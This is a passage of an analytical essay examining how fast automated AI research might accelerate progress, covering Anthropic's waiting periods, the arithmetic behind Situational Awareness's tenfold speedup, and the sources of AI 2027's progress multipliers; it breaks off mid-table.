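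In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still considered a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, but he proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. One such limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to build better ones. The Straits Times reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic would begin with 14 days and might extend this over time.

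Anthropic's two-week wait applies only to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The company can therefore use the new model for alignment research from the first day. During those two weeks, the model can raise the alignment multiplier without raising the capability multiplier. This is a small example of the differential acceleration that Anthropic set as its goal in 2023.

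Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic would go through six more generations of models once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. The table applies the waiting periods to those six generations.

| Wait for each model | Most time gained over six models | Equivalent research time at an alignment multiplier of 2 | At an alignment multiplier of 10 |
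|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 5.5 months | 2.3 years |
| 60 days | 360 days | 2 years | 9.9 years |
| 90 days | 540 days | 3 years | 14.8 years |

These are upper limits, because older models can keep working on capabilities during each wait. Even at its upper limit, Anthropic's own waiting period would gain less than three months, far short of a year or two. The longer waits that Amodei recommends would gain a year to a year and a half. Researchers would have to work more than four times as fast to do as much alignment research in 84 days as in one extra year.

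Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. During the delay, according to The Straits Times, the company shifted staff into monitoring and security work and repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. That work may well have been urgent, but fixing security issues isn't alignment research, so not all of the six weeks count towards the equivalent research years that alignment needs.

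## How does Situational Awareness get from 100 million AI researchers to a decade of progress in a year?

Aschenbrenner assumes that progress speeds up far less than the workforce grows. He estimates that by about 2027 a leading developer could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, hundreds of thousands of times its human staff, and concludes that algorithmic progress would go about 10 times as fast. He calculates the size of the workforce, but the tenfold speedup is his judgement of how much better such a workforce would use a fixed stock of computers.

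Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup is for AI research, so it is closer to what an alignment plan needs than Amodei's tenfold speedup for biology, but it is still a speedup in capabilities progress.

### How he counts 100 million researchers

In a footnote to the intelligence explosion chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner converts chips into money, money into text, and text into hours of human thought. AI models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The calculation has four steps:

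1. A developer has tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, each worth about $1 an hour.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, cost about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens. A dollar therefore buys 33,000 tokens, and the whole fleet produces about a trillion tokens an hour.
3. A person thinks about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. A trillion divided by 6,000 is 167 million people, which he rounds to 200 million.
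4. The developer keeps half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

"Tens of millions" has to mean about 30 million for this to work. With 10 million chips, the same steps give 28 million researchers.

| Input | His value | Data or guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2027 | Tens of millions of A100-equivalents | Forecast from past growth |
| Price of a chip-hour | $1 | Rough market price |
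| Tokens per dollar | 33,000 | Real 2024 price, but a guess for 2027 |
| Human thought | 100 tokens a minute | Guess, based on inner speech |
| Chips kept for experiments | Half | Assumption |

In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner forecasts the number of chips by extending the growth trend in training clusters. He starts from public estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, and assumes that the largest clusters will keep growing about threefold a year. A cluster 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's would have 25 million A100-equivalents. He expects more chips to be used for running finished models than for training them.

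The assumption about token price is shakier, because it requires a 2027 system that can do research to cost no more per token than a 2024 system that could not. There is some precedent for this in GPT-4, which cost about the same at launch as GPT-3 had, although it was far more capable, because better algorithms offset the cost of running a bigger model. But a token of AI reasoning may achieve less than a token of human thought. If an automated researcher needs 1,000 tokens to get as far as a person gets in a minute, the workforce shrinks from 100 million to 10 million.

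Aschenbrenner also expects the AI researchers to run at much more than human speed. He cites a rule from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that a developer can replace *k*³ copies of a model with one copy that runs *k*² times faster. If *k* is 5, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 copies. If the original copies ran at 5 times human speed, the new one runs at 125 times human speed. Aschenbrenner concludes that a developer could have about 1 million researchers running at roughly 100 times human speed.

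That figure seems too high by his own method. It requires 100 million copies at the start, but 100 million human-equivalents running at 5 times human speed are only 20 million copies. Steinhardt's rule would turn those into 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, which would do the work of 20 million people.

Situational Awareness then expects the automated researchers to make themselves faster. A year after GPT-4's release, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ran about 10 times as fast as the original GPT-4, with similar results on reasoning tests. The essay extrapolates from gains like this to 100 million researchers who would each work at 100 times human speed and finish a year's work in under four days, though their experiments would take as long as before.

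### Why a decade is five orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures algorithmic progress by how much less computing power it takes to train a model to the same performance. He counts the savings in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, and estimates the trend at about half an OOM a year. Each year's algorithms therefore need about a third as much computing power as the previous year's.

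Aschenbrenner gives two sources for the trend in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. Erdil and Besiroglu found it in image recognition between 2012 and 2021, where researchers published most of their methods. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found a similar rate in language models from 2012 to 2023, but its estimate has wider error bars and excludes the leading developers' unpublished methods. Aschenbrenner himself estimates from public information that there were 1 to 2 OOMs of progress in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or a quarter to half an OOM a year, which puts his trend at the top of that range.

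At half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a decade of progress is 5 OOMs. Getting all 5 in one year is a progress multiplier of 10 (5 / 0.5). Situational Awareness gives the figures as "5+ OOMs" and "≤1 year", so 10 is the minimum multiplier it implies.

The tenfold speedup applies only to algorithms. Bigger computers add roughly another half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, and automated researchers do not speed that up. Total progress therefore goes from 1 OOM a year to 5.5, which is 5.5 times as fast. This excludes what Situational Awareness calls unhobbling, the gains from putting a trained model to better use.

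Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* reaches a similar figure. Its median estimate is about 6 OOMs in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, which would be 12 years of progress on Aschenbrenner's trend.

### A million times the effort for ten times the progress

Aschenbrenner describes his result as a "10x acceleration from a million times more research effort", and calls it conservative. If progress depends on effort raised to some fixed power, that power has to be 1/6, because the sixth root of a million is 10:

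**progress multiplier = (increase in effort)^(1/6)**

Each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Doubling the workforce makes progress 12% faster, and a workforce ten times as large makes it 47% faster. Doubling the pace takes a workforce 64 times as large.

Situational Awareness never states an exponent, and its figure for research effort varies. The chapter's introduction gives "more than 100,000x", and 100 million AI researchers divided by a few hundred human researchers is less than a million.

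| Increase in effort | How he gets it | Exponent that gives a tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Figure in his introduction | 0.20 (1/5) |
| 330,000 | 100 million divided by 300 human researchers | 0.18 |
| 1 million | Figure he pairs with the tenfold speedup | 0.17 (1/6) |
| 33 million | 100 million at 100 times human speed, divided by 300 | 0.13 |

With an exponent this low, the workforce estimate has little effect on the multiplier. If Aschenbrenner has overcounted the researchers by a factor of 10, the multiplier falls from 10 to 6.8. He is right that his exact numbers are unimportant, but this also means that the estimate of 100 million researchers is a poor reason to believe the multiplier is 10.

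*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discounts extra labour far less than *Situational Awareness* does. It uses an exponent of 0.7 for research and development in general, because about 70% of American spending on it goes to labour. With that exponent, a millionfold increase in labour would speed up research about 16,000 times, before any allowance for duplicated work. But labour's share of spending describes the effect of small changes to today's mix of people and equipment, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a millionfold increase in labour alone.

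### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Aschenbrenner assumes a speedup much smaller than the increase in labour, mainly because the automated researchers would have no more computing power for experiments than the people they replace. He considers this the most important bottleneck.

His main reply is that many experiments can be small, because researchers usually test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. Training the original Transformer, the design behind modern language models, took a few days on 8 chips. He expects that models like GPT-4 will soon count as small, and that a developer could train 100,000 of them in a year. Every efficiency the researchers find would also let them run more experiments on the same chips.

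Aschenbrenner also thinks automated researchers would choose better experiments. An intern at a leading lab told him about repeatedly proposing experiments whose results a senior researcher could already predict. He thinks an AI system could learn to make such predictions from millions of past experiments, and perhaps judge a large training run from its first 1%.

Aschenbrenner also points out that some researchers make 10 times as much progress as others with the same computing power. This supports a multiplier of 10 less strongly than it seems to, because a lab's best researchers already choose many of the experiments it runs. If everyone else matched them, the lab as a whole would progress less than 10 times as fast as it does now.

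Aschenbrenner attributes the objection he finds most compelling to his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the AI companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to the academics' lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand of the academics are as good as the companies' researchers, that most worked on the wrong problems, and that they don't know what the companies know. He adds that Google DeepMind reportedly had far more experiment compute than OpenAI but didn't pull far ahead.

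Bradbury's observation doesn't refute the tenfold speedup. With an exponent of 1/6, ten times as many researchers would speed up progress by only 47%, which would be hard to notice among the many other differences between universities and companies. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether the exponent is 1/6 or zero.

Economists describe this dispute with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra computing power. When σ is between zero and one, extra labour helps only up to a limit, and when σ is one or higher, there is no limit.

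In the standard formula, with labour *L* and computing power *C* equally important at the start:

**progress = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

| σ | Progress multiplier from a million times the labour and the same computing power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 |

The second row is Amdahl's law with an unaccelerated share of one half. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup corresponds to a σ of about 0.77 here, and a fairly small change in σ in either direction gives a very different speedup.

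Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and computing power substitute easily for each other, so limited computing power need not stop an acceleration. In the model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was near zero, which means extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing power.

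The second result is what one would expect if only experiments nearly as large as the leading models are informative. A bigger fleet would then run the same number of useful experiments as before, because each experiment would have grown with it. Aschenbrenner's 100,000 GPT-4-sized tests would help only if their results still hold for much larger models. He concedes that much computing power now goes into checking this before a major training run, and suggests that researchers in a hurry could check only the big gains.

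Whitfill and Wu warn that their measures of research computing power and wages are limited, and they hope to run randomised trials. Their data also come from years when people did nearly all the thinking. For now, the economic evidence is compatible with a multiplier near 1 or far above 10.

Automated researchers also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this inference compute as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour, experiment compute, training compute and data. Aschenbrenner splits the chips evenly between researchers and experiments. By his own discount, halving the workforce would slow the pace by only 11%, so a developer short of experiment compute should probably give experiments much more than half of its chips.

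Training compute is also a problem, because a major training run takes months. Situational Awareness proposes either doing only a handful of runs in the year, each a bigger leap than developers take today, or giving up one of the five orders of magnitude to finish a run in days. It calls the first option "kind of scary", since each new model would be much more capable than the one people had just tested.

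### Tasks that resist automation

Aschenbrenner expects the last 10% of a researcher's job to be particularly hard to automate. His timeline goes through three stages:

| Period | What AI can do | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Most engineering, with blind spots | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 2027–28 | More than 90% of research | 3 times or more |
| 2028–29 | All of it | 10 times or more |

Situational Awareness assumes a threefold speedup for the middle stage, well below the tenfold limit that Amdahl's law sets when 90% of the work is automated. The estimate allows for the remaining human bottlenecks and for trouble coordinating a huge organisation of automated researchers. The essay's best guess is that hard-to-automate tasks delay the tenfold speedup by only a couple of years, because AI research is a small, fully digital part of the economy and another generation of models should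 close the gaps.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes better efficiency, which gets more AI research out of each chip, from better capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Aschenbrenner tends to treat the two as one. The paper's model assumes that research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) between zero and one, so doing more of one task can't fully make up for too little of another. Another 100 million copies of a system that does 90% of the job would therefore help little. The developer needs a more capable system, and Aschenbrenner's footnote about chips and tokens gives no way to predict when one will arrive. The model leaves out experiment compute, so even full automation could yield less than a tenfold speedup.

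### Are there enough ideas left to find?

Aschenbrenner agrees that algorithms can't improve forever. Another 25 orders of magnitude of improvement would mean training a model as good as GPT-4 with fewer than ten arithmetic operations. He thinks 5 more orders of magnitude are likely, because the last decade produced about 5 and current methods are still crude. People also learn from far less data than AI models do, which is decent evidence that much better algorithms exist, though not that anyone will find them within a year.

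The harder objection is that each improvement takes more effort than the last, so automated researchers might only keep progress at its old pace, or speed it up briefly before it slows again. Aschenbrenner replies with a rough calculation. Algorithmic efficiency improved by half an order of magnitude a year, or 100 times in four years, while the research staff of a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold, from tens of people to hundreds. He concludes that a millionfold increase in research effort is far more than a lab needs to keep up, and that it would be a strange coincidence if it were just enough.

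Aschenbrenner's own numbers still imply a slowdown if the workforce stays fixed. If a tenfold increase in staff kept the pace steady over 2 OOMs, and the exponent on effort is 1/6, then a fixed workforce slows by about 17% with every OOM. Starting at 5 OOMs a year, it would be down to about 2 a year by the end of the fifth OOM, and the decade of progress would take about 20 months. Aschenbrenner expects the workforce to grow, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run each researcher. If every gain in training efficiency increases the number of researchers by the same factor, the pace rises.

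A bigger problem with the calculation is that, by Aschenbrenner's own trend, the computing power used to train leading models also grew about 100-fold in four years. If experiment compute grew with it, chips may explain much of the progress he attributes to staff, and his automated researchers would have to make progress without that growth. In that case, the dispute over ideas is again a dispute over experiment compute.

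### How his forecasts look in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's chip forecasts have held up well. He expected the largest cluster to have the computing power of about 100,000 H100s in 2024 and a million in 2026. (The H100 is the A100's successor, and he counts it as two to three A100s.) Epoch AI lists a site with 100,000 in September 2024 and one with 300,000 in June 2025. It finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months, which is almost exactly half an order of magnitude a year. If the trend continued, the largest site would pass a million by the end of 2026.

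According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's AI chips now equal about 20 million H100s, or 40 to 60 million A100s. That matches the "tens of millions" in the *Situational Awareness* footnote, but no single developer has all of them. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI had 10% or somewhat more at the end of 2025. A 10% share of today's total is 4 to 6 million A100-equivalents, enough to run 11 to 17 million AI researchers by the essay's method if OpenAI stops serving customers. With the essay's exponent, that workforce would give a multiplier of about 7.

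Situational Awareness's assumption about token prices is harder to check, because it depends on the price of a system that can replace a researcher. Prices for a fixed level of ability were already falling quickly when it was written, with OpenAI charging 4 to 6 times less for a GPT-4-level model within about a year of GPT-4's release. But cheaper tokens add researchers only if the model can do a researcher's job.

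The number of agents at work is far below Aschenbrenner's estimate. OpenAI's agents do 5.7 agent-days of work per researcher per day. Even if each agent-day were worth a full day of a person's work, which is doubtful, total effort would be 6.7 times its old level, and an exponent of 1/6 would give a multiplier of about 1.4. Aschenbrenner's timeline has a multiplier of 1.5 to 2 for this period. METR found that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI help, which is within that range. The tenfold stage is still a forecast for 2028 or later.

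### The same speedup as danger and remedy

Aschenbrenner does not state an alignment multiplier. In the Superalignment chapter of Situational Awareness, he asks whether automated alignment research will keep up with automated capabilities research, and gives two reasons it might not. Alignment has fewer clear, trustworthy measures of success, and an international race would push developers to put capabilities first.

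Situational Awareness proposes that people do the first part of the work, aligning systems somewhat smarter than themselves. They would use much the same methods as in OpenAI's plan, and would also study how a model trained on problems people can judge behaves on problems they can't. Aschenbrenner and his OpenAI colleagues tested a version of this by having a small model supervise a larger one. The larger model performed better than its supervisor but below its own full ability.

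If people can trust the resulting systems, Situational Awareness would then have millions of automated researchers work out how to align much smarter ones. Others would work on protecting the models from theft and on defences against biological attacks. Situational Awareness doesn't say which alignment problems the automated researchers would solve, or how long people would take to solve them.

Situational Awareness argues that alignment will need help from automated research because automated research speeds up AI progress tenfold. That speedup takes AI from roughly human level to far beyond it in perhaps less than a year, and the systems at the end may work on entirely different principles. For example, early systems may reason in English that people can read, but it expects later ones to reason in ways that nobody can follow.

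Situational Awareness calls for developers to have extremely high confidence in their alignment methods before each new order of magnitude (OOM). An OOM of algorithmic progress takes two years at the old pace and 73 days at ten times that pace. If alignment research also speeds up tenfold, researchers still get the equivalent of two years' work per OOM. If it speeds up only threefold, they get the equivalent of about seven months. They get more alignment research done per OOM than before only if the alignment multiplier is higher than the capabilities multiplier, or if the developer slows capabilities down.

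Aschenbrenner says developers should be willing to commit "a large fraction of their compute" to automated alignment research if necessary, but he gives no percentage. If his discount on labour also applies to alignment, most of the benefit would come from extra experiments, because raising alignment's share of the automated researchers from 20% to 80% would speed the work up by only 26%.

He would also use part of the lead to get more assurance on safety. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he gives the example of a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. That would add five years' worth of alignment research at an alignment multiplier of 10, or a year and a half at 3. In *IV. The Project*, where he predicts that the US government will take over the effort, he gives the example of delaying the next training run by three months. He thinks American companies would have to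 coordinate such delays, because competition could otherwise push them all to race ahead.

This plan requires the United States and its allies to be far enough ahead of China to have time for safety work. Aschenbrenner considers an early treaty with China fanciful and relies on a large lead, such as two years. With a lead of only two months, he writes, "we have no margin at all for safety".

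## Where do AI 2027's multipliers come from?

Most of AI 2027's multipliers come from the judgement of two forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, supported by a few small surveys. They explain their reasoning in the takeoff forecast, the April 2025 supplement that estimates how fast AI would advance once it can do all the coding in AI research. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because they think there isn't enough evidence to do without it. The forecast has four multipliers, one for each of four increasingly capable kinds of AI, whereas Aschenbrenner has a single tenfold speedup for everything after full automation.

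| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone (median) | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 1.5 to 10 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 2.3 to 380 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

A superhuman coder finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder, but people still decide what to study. The company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole research job as well as the best human researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar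 advantage over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

The human-only times assume that the company's researchers get no help from AI and no more computing power. The medians add up to 118 years, yet the forecast has AI cover the whole distance in about one. To convert between the two, Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially during each step. If a step needs *T* human-only years and the multiplier climbs from *a* to *b*, this works out to:

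**calendar years = *T* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)**

With 19 human-only years and a multiplier that climbs from 25 to 250, the step takes 0.3 years. The last step covers 95 human-only years in two months. Under the formula, the 2,000 multiplier has little effect on the date. If the multiplier stayed at 250, the last step would take four and a half months, and superintelligence would arrive less than three months later than forecast.

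### The 5: faster coding and better-run experiments

The first multiplier starts from a 100-fold speedup in coding. The definition of a superhuman coder includes a factor of 30 for speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise this to about 100 because there are also more copies, and every copy codes as well as the best person.

Fast coding leaves the wait for experiments untouched, so they ask what a company could do differently if coding were almost free. They list four gains and one loss:

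| Change | Estimated effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Lending most of the computers to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Losing fewer experiments to bugs and idle machines | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The first gain is the largest. Suppose a company's best team has 20% of the computers. Getting the other 80% today might make the team only 1.5 times as fast, because the machines would sit idle while people wrote the next piece of code. If coding were almost instant, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished, and the extra computers could make it up to 5 times as fast.

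Multiplying the midpoints of the five ranges gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. AI 2027 settles on 5 and calls it a guess. The calculation uses no survey or measurement.

### The 25: three methods, two of them based on surveys

For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first added gains such as better choices of experiments to the same list and multiplied everything together again. The result was 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900, and they set it aside because it "feels too high".

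AI 2027 was probably right to reject it, but this casts doubt on the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, which comes from the same kind of list. People tend to overestimate the total when they multiply many separate gains. In one of the surveys AI 2027 used, employees' estimates of individual gains multiplied to about 14, while their direct estimates of the overall speedup averaged about 5. If the superhuman coder's list overestimates by as much, its multiplier is closer to 2 than to 5.

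The second method is based on a hypothetical company where everyone works 30 times faster but has the same computers, so each person has only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of their own working time. To estimate how much this would slow people down, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers about how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60% of their current speed, and the answers ranged from 20% to 100%.

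The forecast lowers the 60% to 40% on the grounds that research at the leading companies depends more on computing power than safety research does. A Twitter poll of 185 people informed this adjustment. Its median respondent expected to work between 1.2 and 2 times as fast with ten times the computing power, whereas the median in the Slack poll was 1.18 times.

AI 2027 next extrapolates from a tenth of the computing power to a thirtieth. It calculates a speed of 22% and a speedup of about 7 (30 × 0.22), but its formula gives 26% and a speedup of nearly 8. This small error matters much less than the choice of 40% for the speed at a tenth of the computing power. The poll's median of 60% would give a speedup of 14, and its lowest answer would give 3.

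Three adjustments turn this 7 into the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher:

- Having 30 times as many researchers triples the speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated this by brainstorming what the extra researchers could do, and give a range of 1.5 to 6.
- Making everyone as good as the best researcher multiplies the speed by 2.5.
- A lack of diversity among the copies cuts the speed roughly in half. They call this a wild guess.

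The product is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

The factor of 2.5 comes from the survey that matters most to the forecast. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best instead of the median. The median answer was 6.25, higher than the 4 the forecasters had expected. Because a real company has a mix of abilities, they used the square root of 6.25, or 2.5, which counts half of the gain on a multiplicative scale.

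The third method uses a March 2024 survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, working 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing as usual. Their estimates of the resulting speedup in AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this average because the survey asked about all AI progress, while their multiplier covers only algorithms. They then multiplied by 2.5 because the copies in their scenario would be of the best researchers, which gave 24.

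AI 2027 settles on a multiplier of 25 and describes the close agreement between its second and third methods as surprising. But both methods include a factor of 2.5 from the same eight people, so their agreement can't confirm that factor. Without it, both give about 10, which is also Aschenbrenner's figure for full automation. The figure of 10 is better supported than 25, although it still rests on the opinions of eleven people and several adjustments.

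### The 250 and the 2,000

The two highest multipliers are extrapolations from differences among human researchers. The eight friends also estimated how much of the gap between the median and best researchers comes from *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Their median answer was a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two such gaps above the best person. 3.25 squared is about 10, and multiplying that by 25 gives a multiplier of 250.

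For artificial superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a further advance 1.25 times as large. That would multiply the speed by another 18, but they reduce this to 8 because they expect diminishing returns. The resulting multiplier is 2,000 (8 × 250) rather than about 4,400.

| Multiplier | What came from people's answers | What the forecasters judged for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing | The 100-fold coding speedup and all five ranges |
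| 25 | Speed with a tenth of the computing power (6 people), best against median researchers (8), pace with 30 fast copies each (5) | The cut from 60% to 40%, the gain from extra researchers, the loss from blind spots, and the decision to drop 417 |
| 250 | The effect of research taste (8 people) | That the pattern continues far above the best human |
| 2,000 | Nothing new | The size of the advance and the cut from 18 to 8 |

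The same eight people's answers therefore affect all three of the higher multipliers. These answers are also opinions about hypothetical companies, since no company has ever consisted only of its best researchers. They are better than nothing, as the forecasters say of their polls, but we can't tell from them whether the multiplier is closer to 10 or 50.

In the forecast, multipliers above 25 require AI with better research taste than any human's. More and faster copies of the best researcher would soon run out of computing power for experiments, so further gains have to come from learning more from each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better at this than the best people. They argue that ability doesn't level off among the best human researchers, so it probably extends well beyond them.

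That is a reasonable argument that the best humans are not at the limit. It gives much less indication of how far away the limit is, and AI 2027 calls its own reasoning on this "highly speculative". AI 2027 also notes that the story would go much the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000.

### The values in the story

In *AI 2027* itself, the multiplier rises as OpenBrain builds better systems. The last column shows the speed of overall AI progress, which equals (multiplier + 1) / 2 because the half that comes from more computing power doesn't speed up.

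| Date in the story | System | Multiplier for algorithms | Overall speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's systems | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 |

The scenario rounds these overall speeds to about 2 for March and about 5 for June. Some people expect a shortage of computing power to make the takeoff last decades. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, replies in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use the same computers more efficiently.

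The story's multipliers differ slightly from the forecast's. In the story, Agent-3 is a superhuman coder with a multiplier of 4, while the forecast gives a superhuman coder 5. OpenBrain reaches 25, the forecast's value for a superhuman AI researcher, in August, and Agent-4 is at 50 by September.

*AI 2027* estimates that if OpenBrain removed its human researchers in June, research would slow by half, reducing the multiplier from 10 to 5. These researchers no longer write code, but some still have better research taste than the AI.

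By September that advantage has gone. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, nominally the labour of 15 million researchers, each better than any human. The multiplier is still only 50, because OpenBrain doesn't have enough computers for all the experiments the copies could run. The two endings then use their own multipliers, including 70, 20, 200 and 150 in the slowdown ending.

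The early values have held up fairly well. The nearly twofold speedup that METR found at Anthropic is close to AI 2027's value for January 2027. But this is weak evidence about the later values, because they depend on AI that can replace researchers as well as help them.

### Does Amdahl's law rule out a 2,000-fold speedup?

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argued that it probably does. At a multiplier of 2,000, the unaccelerated share can be at most 0.05%, or about one hour of a working year. He thought that AI research involves too many different activities for the share to be that small, including cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety.

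In the discussion below the article, Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is far better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but little help with the last 10, those 10 still take at least 1% of the original time. Progress can then be at most 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already replied to this kind of objection in their forecast. They imagine an AI that can't speed up running experiments, which takes half of researchers' time. It could still more than double the pace of research by choosing experiments that teach researchers much more. They are right that Amdahl's law doesn't prevent this, because the law assumes a fixed amount of work and better choices reduce that amount. But Newman doubted that better choices could compensate for every other bottleneck.

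Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied more effectively, pointing out that the milestones depend on the AI's weakest relevant skill, so a superhuman AI researcher has to outperform people even at the relevant task it does worst. It would then also do Newman's last 10 activities about 30 times faster, which raises his limit from 100 to 3,000.

Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew the objection. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, not everyone whose work goes into a better model. But he added that such a broad definition might make the milestones take longer to reach. The broad definition makes the multiplier easier to defend, but it means that an AI that is excellent at most of the job and poor at a few parts doesn't count as a superhuman AI researcher, so the forecast gives no reason to expect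 a multiplier of 25 from it.

Lifland expects fewer such weak spots than Newman does. Coding projects that take people months also involve vague goals and results that are hard to check along the way, so an AI that can handle them should have learned much of the judgement that other research needs. This is plausible, but it is an argument about future training, and Newman still sees a large gap between how well AI does on tests and how useful it is at work.

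Newman still found the highest multipliers hard to believe, because computing power, real-world data and the number of human experts would stay nearly fixed. One commenter replied by imagining an AI company with only 300 researchers, all of ordinary ability but working 100 times slower than normal. The commenter argued that this company would surely progress far more slowly than OpenAI on the same computers, so more, better and faster researchers should progress far more quickly.

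The comparison is not quite symmetrical, because slow researchers leave computers idle, while fast researchers are still limited to the computers they have. They would have to get more out of each experiment, and the forecast relies on research taste for that.

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes what a speedup of this size could consist of. Newman reaches a figure of 2,500 by multiplying four improvements: choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times as much from each, no longer losing half of them to bugs, and using 25 times less computing power per experiment. He writes that any one of these would be a remarkable achievement and that the scenario needs something like all of them.

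Newman's doubts about the first multiplier are more relevant to plans that start soon. By Amdahl's law, automating 80% of the work gives a multiplier of at most 5. Newman expects much less because progress also needs chips and data, so reaching 5 would take much more automation or better choices of experiments. The first superhuman coder would have to be built without help from one.

He also thinks the pace leaves too little time to learn from real use. When Waymo rented a parking lot in San Francisco for its self-driving cars, the cars began honking at one another in the middle of the night, a problem its developers had evidently not foreseen. A company that makes a year of progress every week would have to find such problems in simulation.

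### The human-only years are just as uncertain

How soon AI reaches the next milestone depends on both the multiplier and the amount of research needed. To estimate the 19 years between a superhuman and a superintelligent AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the point at which AI matches the company's median researcher. They assume that researchers will have done about ten years' worth of work by then, and that people alone would need five more years to build a superhuman AI researcher, which would increase total research by half, to 15 years.

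The next step is twice as large, so AI 2027 assumes that total research grows by 50% two more times, from 15 years to about 34. The next step therefore takes about 19 years of research. If AI 2027 had guessed ten years for the first step instead of five, the same method would have given 60 years for the next one.

Models of this kind often express such assumptions as *r*, the number of times the value of AI labour doubles when total research doubles. When *r* is above 1, AI that improves itself does so faster and faster, even on a fixed set of computers. The 19-year estimate implies an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report on AI takeoff uses a similar model, put *r* at 2 in 2022 and has since lowered it to 1.2.

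The table uses his values in the forecast's calculation. It keeps the multipliers of 25 and 250 and the forecast's assumption that a superhuman AI researcher is about five times as productive as a median one.

| *r* | Human-only years from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 4 months |
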